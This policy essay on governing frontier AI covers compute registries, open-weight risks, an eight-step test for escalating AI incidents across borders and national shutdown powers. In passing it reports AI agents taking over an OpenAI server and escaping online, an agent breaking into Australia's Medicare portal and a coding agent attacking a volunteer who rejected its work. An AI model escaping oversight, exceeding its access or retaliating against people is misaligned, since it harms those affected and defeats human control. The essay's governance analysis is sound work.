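If a downloadable equivalent appears three months after a model's release and detecting the danger takes one month, two months remain to act. In the hypothetical EU case of a model that could break into water treatment plants, the Commission requested a withdrawal 165 days after the scientific panel's alert. If the panel had sent its alert a month after the model's release, the request would have come about 195 days after release. With a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, a downloadable equivalent would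 be appearing at about the same time.

Late action can still do some good, because having a copy of a model does not mean being able to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. Most people who want to use such a model must rent access from a hosting company, and a regulator could require hosts to check who their customers are. However, a criminal group with enough money could buy the chips, and smaller models will become as capable as Kimi K3 is now.

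Once containment has failed, protecting the targets may be the better remedy. In an offline experiment, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but users had not yet received. The model produced working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart and colleagues. No order against a closed model would prevent this, but software makers could shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it. A response plan for a dangerous ability should therefore begin with deciding whether to restrict the model and warning those it could harm, both on the same day.

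Synthetic drugs weaken narcotics control in a similar way. But their makers need chemicals and have to produce every batch, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can run it repeatedly.

These facts favour testing open-weight models before release, when a halt can still work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews did not yet cover these models. Early restrictions would also hinder defenders who use them, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 in July. Tests before release should therefore look for specific dangerous abilities rather than treat openness itself as a danger.

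### What outsiders can see

A grain shipment passes through ports and at least two governments record it, but a training run takes place on a company's computers, where outsiders cannot easily tell it from other work. In this respect AI resembles wheat stored in silos, which is the hardest part of the food supply to monitor.

The problem extends to promises of restraint, such as Anthropic's recent delay in training new frontier models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already described a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk.

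That reasoning suggests an improvement that would take little work. Before each large training run, a developer could file the planned date, size and safeguards with a regulator, with penalties for false statements, and report any later change. An evaluator working inside the developer could check the filing against the computers' records, since the filing alone would not prove that the developer had kept to its plan.

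### The case for counting chips

Some writers think governments should be monitoring the chips, data centres and electricity that the most powerful AI needs, rather than its abilities. These inputs can be counted, they argue, while abilities may be hard to measure. Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that cloud companies already log and bill computing by the hour. A regulator could cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training and let developers trade permits, as polluters do in the EU's carbon market. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing.

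Belfield adds that hardware production is unusually concentrated. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Governments could give every advanced chip a unique number, record who owns it and send inspectors to check a random sample.

People can count the hardware, at least roughly. In January 2026 the world had computing capacity equal to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI derived this from financial reports and analysts' estimates, without any legal power to demand records. A government registry with that power could produce a much better count. Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to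 China.

The unit is not entirely stable, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in one quarter of 2026 the chip designer Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips than in the quarter before, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. Raw computing power is also an incomplete measure. Over a year, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and the links between chips. A registry would need to revise its conversion rates regularly, but engineers could manage that.

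The link between quantity and danger is weaker for AI training than for a pollutant such as carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it. The same number of training operations produces a more capable model for a skilled developer than for a less skilled one, and will produce a more capable model next year than this year. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 20,000. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run that produced the same abilities would need about 3,300 chips after one year and 560 after two. Inspectors would be unlikely to miss a run on 20,000 chips, but a run on 560 might be one tenant in an ordinary data centre. Electricity use would not identify the smaller run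 either, because the same chips also serve customers.

Belfield concedes that large algorithmic improvements, or advances in spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the algorithmic improvements have happened. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that it covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, a compute threshold would still catch the strongest models when they first appear, but not later models that match them with less compute.

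Christoph's permits would also require the judgement they were meant to avoid, because the number a developer needs would depend on independent evaluations of its model's safeguards and risks. Those evaluations have all the difficulties of capability scores. Christoph accepts that computing power is not itself harm and that permits could be only one part of a wider system.

Counting hardware is most useful for decisions that do not have to be exact or immediate. Governments can use the counts to identify which companies can train frontier models or run very large numbers of agents, to decide where to place evaluators, and to limit how fast a company expands. Like the oil treaty's reserve rule, counting hardware helps governments prepare, but restrictions on a particular model still have to be triggered by tests or incidents.

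### Rules for products that keep changing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has dealt with a related problem. Makers of diagnostic software want to retrain it on new data, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new application. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. In guidance completed two years later, the agency asks manufacturers of AI software to describe their planned changes, how they will develop and test each one, and how they will control the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without applying again.

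A program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might have a plan that allows retraining on images from new scanners. The manufacturer could release a new version only if it still found at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans without raising more false alarms. If the manufacturer wanted the program to look for tumours as well, it would need a new application, because the plan covers only strokes.

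Parts of a general-purpose model would suit this arrangement. When the US government let Fable 5 return, it could have agreed with Anthropic on a plan for the classifiers that block cyberattacks, so that both sides knew which changes they needed to discuss. Anthropic might have been free to retrain the classifiers every week as long as they stopped 99% of a confidential set of attempts and allowed a stated share of harmless requests. A larger change, such as giving the model direct control of users' computers, would have required new tests by CAISI.

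The arrangement would work less well for a new generation of models. The maker of a medical device can list the ways it might fail because the device has a stated purpose, but nobody can write a complete list for a model that may have abilities its developer did not expect. A plan for such a model should therefore also include a rule that if a test reveals an ability outside the plan, permission to make further changes stops until an outside evaluator has examined that ability. The FDA also has the legal power to keep a device off the market, which no American agency has over AI models in general.

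A government can set an expiry date for thresholds. In January 2020 the US Commerce Department placed a temporary export control on software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. The control would lapse after a year unless the department extended it, which it did in January 2021. An expiry date forces officials to decide whether to renew a rule, although they can renew it out of habit without examining the evidence.

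Current compute thresholds lack even this prompt for revision. The European Commission may amend the EU's threshold as algorithms improve, but it has no deadline for doing so. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

If the threshold simply disappeared on its expiry date, developers would gain from delaying its renewal. It would be better to lower the threshold automatically, for example by a factor of six each year, unless the agency published evidence for a different number. As with the oil treaty's compulsory measures, the burden would fall on those who opposed the change. The agency would have to act to keep a threshold high, and small developers covered by a lower one could show why it should not apply to them.

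A yearly adjustment would still be too slow for a model that appears in February with an unexpected ability. The agency would also need the power to designate a single model by name based on test results, as the European Commission can. The designation could lapse after 90 days, roughly the present overall lag of open-weight models, unless new tests supported it.

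## Incidents that cross borders

When an American company's AI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, no international rule required anyone to warn the Australian government. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for deciding which AI incidents need a response from several governments. The paper compares AI laws with reporting systems in health, nuclear safety, finance and computer security, and reduces 27 possible criteria to eight. The test has no legal force, but it would help governments agree on which incidents to share information about, while each kept its own laws for responding.

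### Eight questions and three outcomes

An official asks the questions in order and stops at the first answer that determines the outcome. *Escalate* means calling for a joint international response. *Alert* means giving other governments information, or offering help to a government that cannot cope alone. *No action* means leaving the incident to national authorities and the developer.

| Step | Question | Result |
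|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | If not, no action; if unclear, investigate further |
| 2 | Is the system within the test's scope? | If not, no action |
| 3 | Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to stop its system? | If any answer is yes, escalate at once |
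| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them as a group |
| 5 | Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic? | If both, escalate |
| 6 | Do countries need to cooperate to contain the incident or respond to its spread? | If so, escalate; some lesser cases get an alert |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | If so, escalate |
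| 8 | Has a severe near miss revealed a weakness that other systems may share? | If so, alert; otherwise no action |

In step 6, the official escalates if harm is confirmed in two countries. If harm is still spreading across a border, the official escalates when containment needs action abroad or when the harm is irreversible, and otherwise sends an alert.

For step 7, Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers: halting the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the damage to society. Each layer gets a value *D* between 0 (fully reversible) and 1 (permanent), and officials use the worst plausible value until they know more. If someone has poisoned a model's training data, the developer may be able to block the source within hours, so *D* is near 0 for the first layer. But *D* is near 1 for the third layer if removing the effect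 means retraining the model at a cost nobody will pay. The reasoning, which comes from environmental economics, is that keeping options open has value when damage may be permanent and better information is on its way, so officials should be slow to dismiss a case.

### The Grok images, step by step

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. At the peak there were about 6,700 images an hour. The case passes through most of the test:

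1. Grok made the images, so AI was clearly a cause.
2. The system is within scope.
3. None of the three immediate triggers applies.
4. Thousands of users acted separately, but they used the same ability in the same way, so the official assesses the images as a group.
5. The images caused harm in several categories, including privacy and civil rights. In each category the harm reaches only level 3 of 5, below the "severe" level that would lead to escalation.
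6. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, which is good evidence of harm in more than one country. The official escalates.

Step 7 would have supported the same result, because nobody can recall images that have spread online.

The outcome seems right, but step 5 did not work well. The severity scale describes tangible losses and has no way to combine moderate harms across several categories. It also gives no extra weight to harm to children, although nearly a tenth of the images researchers recovered depicted minors. Elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues rate the same images, taken together, at level 4 or 5, which would have ended the assessment at step 5. Officials working under time pressure would probably disagree about the level too.

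### The ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues ran ten documented incidents through the test and changed details of most of them to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason, or what would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Severe harm to critical infrastructure in several countries |
| Grok images | Escalate | Harm in at least twelve jurisdictions |
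| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Deaths, and models in use worldwide |
| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severe when its incidents are assessed together |
| Russian propaganda planted for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Spread across borders and hard to reverse |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Would escalate if thieves had used the exposed access tokens to move money |
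| Coding agent published an attack on a volunteer who rejected its work | Alert | Could become severe if many agents did the same |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | No action | Would escalate at once if an AI system had helped make the poison |
| Reported Israeli use of AI to select military targets | No action | Military use |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a Canadian school shooting | No action | Would get a full assessment if the chatbot had encouraged the attacker |

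Two of the results do not follow the test's rules. Step 2 is supposed to exclude no field, yet it excludes the military case, probably the gravest of the ten. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether the suspect had used AI, and step 1 requires officials to investigate such doubts before closing a case. Gomez and colleagues raise the idea of adding a "hold for investigation" status and of referring military cases to another body. Both changes are worth making.

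### Rules that miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues also compared the test with EU and Californian law and found three features that could cause regulators to miss incidents. The most important is that most reporting triggers require confirmed harm. Suppose someone steals the weights of a model that can design pathogens. The developer may discover the theft within a day but cannot find out what the thief does with the weights. California's law makes the theft reportable only if a death or injury follows, and by then it may be too late to act. Step 3 follows their reasoning that incidents should be escalated without confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects.

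Another weakness is that regulators assess each event separately. One distressing conversation with a chatbot, or one fake news article, rarely meets a threshold, though a million may do serious damage. Step 4 groups incidents that share a cause, but only if they occur within about 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the type of cause. In the Russian campaign, for example, investigators linked the incidents months or years afterwards, when these windows had closed. They relied on intelligence work and journalism because most of the incidents left no useful trace in any developer's systems.

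Thresholds written in legal language can also be hard to apply. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. An engineer on call cannot work out whether such an infringement has occurred, so Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree beforehand on measurable substitutes.

The breaches of 2026 came after the paper and provide a further test. When OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal server, it could still switch the server off, so step 3 would probably not have applied. Step 8 might have produced an alert six days before the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Once the agents were back on the internet, OpenAI no longer controlled them. That fits step 3 well, but the company did not know it had lost control, and even a trigger that doesn't require harm works only if someone notices the event.

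The Medicare breach would probably have warranted only an alert. The known effects were in one country, the agent had stopped, and it had apparently seen no patients' records. Yet Australia needed the help of a company on another continent to learn what had happened. The test gives more weight to where harm occurs and spreads than to where its cause lies. The paper does recommend agreeing beforehand on how to handle incidents that are detected in one country but originate in another.

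### The risk of too many alarms

An early trigger will produce more false alarms. Suppose that governments receive 1,000 reports a year, of which ten need a joint response:

| Rule | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trigger, which catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| Trigger requiring confirmed harm, which catches 50% and wrongly flags 1% | 5 | about 10 | 33% |

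The early trigger catches four more real cases but also raises 40 more false alarms. These numbers are invented, and the ten test cases can't be used to estimate real ones. Gomez and colleagues chose those cases to cover difficult types of incident, so the cases show where the test misses incidents but not how often it would raise an alarm over something trivial.

The value of the extra alarms depends on what happens after each one. Officials could easily handle forty unnecessary phone calls, but that many unnecessary shutdowns would discredit the system within months. An early trigger therefore makes sense if it obliges governments only to share information, and if stronger measures require stronger evidence. The EU's qualified alert works this way.

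Ongoing harms cause a different kind of overload. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 560,000 people at the time, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. They live all over the world, so step 6 would call for escalation every week. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado) suggests agreeing on a baseline for such harms and responding when the rate changes. Banks treat fraud similarly, expecting some losses every month and investigating when they rise above a set limit. But setting a baseline would mean judging how much harm to tolerate, and at present each company makes that judgement for itself.

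### What a government could do with an alert

An alert helps only if the government that receives it can act. Gomez and colleagues found no register of which countries could investigate or contain an AI incident, so there is no data to answer the question about national capacity in step 6. National laws on halting AI also differ greatly. Perez reprints South Korea's provisions from official English texts and those of Vietnam and China in unofficial translations.

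| Law | Condition | Who decides | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident | The competent state agency | Suspension or recall |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | A violation of the act | The Minister of Science and ICT | Order to stop or correct the violation |
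| China, measures on generative AI (2023) | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | The responsible regulator | Suspension of the service |
| China, measures on human-like AI (2026) | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | The responsible regulator | Order to stop the service |
| United Kingdom | No law specific to AI models | No one | None |

Under Article 35, Vietnam's authorities can also have a system suspended or shut down without an incident having occurred, if they find that it risks causing serious harm. But this power applies only to systems that were running when the law took effect in March 2026, and only during the grace period their owners have to comply. That period ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in health care, education and finance.

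An agency in South Korea might demand an emergency shutdown that a company is unable to carry out, because the minister may recommend that companies build the means for one but cannot require it under the same article. The newer act allows an order only against a company that has broken the act, so a company that has met all its duties could keep a dangerous system running. The fine for defying an order is at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

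Chinese regulators normally start with a warning or an order to correct the fault. Under the 2026 measures, which cover chatbots that imitate human personalities, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records, without waiting for an official to decide. The 2023 measures let the internet regulator have foreign services blocked, which is useful when the developer is beyond China's reach. However, they apply only to services offered to the public in China, not to models that a company is still testing.

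Britain has no general AI statute, and the legislation that the government promised in 2024 has not become law. The AI Security Institute has no power to issue orders. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can impose large fines under the Online Safety Act 2023 and, in serious cases, ask a court to block a service. It opened an investigation into X over the Grok images in January 2026. The Act's powers concern harmful content on certain online services, so they would be of little use against an AI agent breaking into servers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations in a grave emergency. These could presumably forbid the use of a dangerous model, but they would lapse after 30 days. No government has used this power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

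Suppose an American developer warned all four governments that its agents had escaped and were running on rented computers across Asia and Europe, with nobody yet hurt. Vietnamese officials would have to decide whether this was a serious incident. South Korea could demand a shutdown only if lives were at risk. China's measures would not apply, because they deal with services for the public and the agents are not such a service. British ministers would have to ask for help or declare an emergency. Police might be able to seize the computers under ordinary criminal law if they could find them. Perez proposes an emergency power over the infrastructure that AI agents need, such as cloud computing. This power would suit the case much better than a power to suspend a service.

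Even a strong national power ends at the border. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* points out that Indonesia could ban Grok at home but could not make anyone act elsewhere. Most governments can do no more than protect their own users unless the alert also reaches the country where the developer or the computers are.

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

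Public health already has an international system for reporting emergencies under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties. A government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Governments must always report four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, even if there is only one case. Gomez and colleagues cite this list as a precedent for their step 3. For other events, a government must notify the WHO if at least two of four criteria are met: the impact is serious, the event is unusual, it could spread abroad, and other countries might restrict travel or trade.

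WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, after hearing from a committee of outside experts and from the country concerned. That country cannot veto the decision. The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations on matters such as testing, isolation and travel. These are not binding and lapse after three months unless renewed. A country whose own measures go further and seriously disrupt international traffic must report them to WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons.

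The committee met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided over whether the outbreak was an emergency. It complained that WHO had no level of alert short of a full emergency, and asked for an intermediate one. The Director-General declared an emergency a week later, when fewer than 100 cases were known outside China. WHO advised against restricting travel and trade, and urged countries to prepare to find and isolate cases.

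By 7 February WHO knew of about 70 governments that had restricted travel against its advice, and only about a third of them had reported it. An independent panel later concluded that much of the world had waited to see what would happen and lost the month of February. Ignoring the advice was not always a mistake, since strict border controls probably helped some island countries such as New Zealand. But failing to report and failing to prepare are harder to defend, and WHO had no penalty for either.

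The experience supports having an alert below the level of full escalation, as Gomez and colleagues propose. When governments amended the health regulations in 2024, they instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The health system's annual self-assessments may be easier to copy. Countries rate their own readiness against 35 indicators, so WHO has some idea before an outbreak of which countries will need help. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar self-assessment for AI. Governments may overstate their readiness, but officials would at least know whom to contact.

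AI would also need a different system for reporting incidents. A health ministry usually learns of an outbreak from its own hospitals and laboratories, while the first evidence of an AI incident is often in a private company's logs. A treaty that required only governments to notify one another would have had no effect in the Medicare case until OpenAI chose to disclose the incident.

### The Future Society's proposals

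The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has made the most detailed proposals for connecting national systems. Its main report, introduced in Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), sets out six pillars for detecting and responding to incidents jointly. The report's third recommendation, which Perez cites, is to give the bodies that would have to act on incident data a legal right to it. They would then depend less on what companies volunteer. Caio Vieira Machado co-wrote the report and also worked on the escalation test, so the two projects are not independent.

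The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* draws on a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. It recommends secure communication channels for incidents that affect several countries, shared collections of incident reports, and money for countries that lack the staff to respond. It also calls on governments to define emergency powers in advance, with stated conditions for using them, and to practise with simulated incidents. It recommends national systems that can exchange information rather than a single set of rules for everyone.

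That preference is sensible because governments can share a reporting form without agreeing on when to shut a model down, and some participants doubted that countries with such different attitudes to risk would ever accept a common standard. But a company could still choose to operate where the rules are mildest. In October 2026 The Future Society added that governments need both the ability to respond at home and dedicated channels for warning one another. The comparison of national powers suggests that either would be of limited use alone.

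A new organisation may not be necessary. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that existing bodies can adopt protocols without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's office for digital technologies could draw up a procedure for incidents that cross borders.

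### The institutes' network and the UN panel

Government testing institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Its founders were the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Kenya. In late 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare testing methods and run joint tests, including one on AI agents in 2025.

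The network is a technical forum with no authority over developers or its own members, so it cannot demand access to a model, require a member to pass on a report, or order a halt. Most of the institutes also lack these powers at home and rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Future Society wants the network to develop common reporting standards and procedures for sharing information during an incident. Members could agree to both, though secrecy laws and contracts with developers might limit what they could share.

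The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a narrower role. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel reviews existing research and produces one report a year for a UN meeting on AI governance. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel also answers questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its remit excludes military AI.

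This mandate does not let the panel investigate an incident, obtain a company's records or declare an emergency. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, can issue alerts that require the AI Office to decide whether to act. The UN panel could still help a future alarm system, for instance by reviewing the evidence on which early signs have preceded serious harm. It could not operate the alarm itself, because it produces one report a year.

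Political interest in stronger arrangements is growing. By early November 2026, thirty countries and the EU had endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, according to The Future Society, which urged them to start with rules they can verify. A disaster might speed things up further, and *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines that possibility. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention on early warning. It obliges a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across a border, but gives nobody the power to close a reactor. A similar duty for AI would be a modest step, but it would have to cover incidents that companies discover during testing, because the breaches of 2026 began there.
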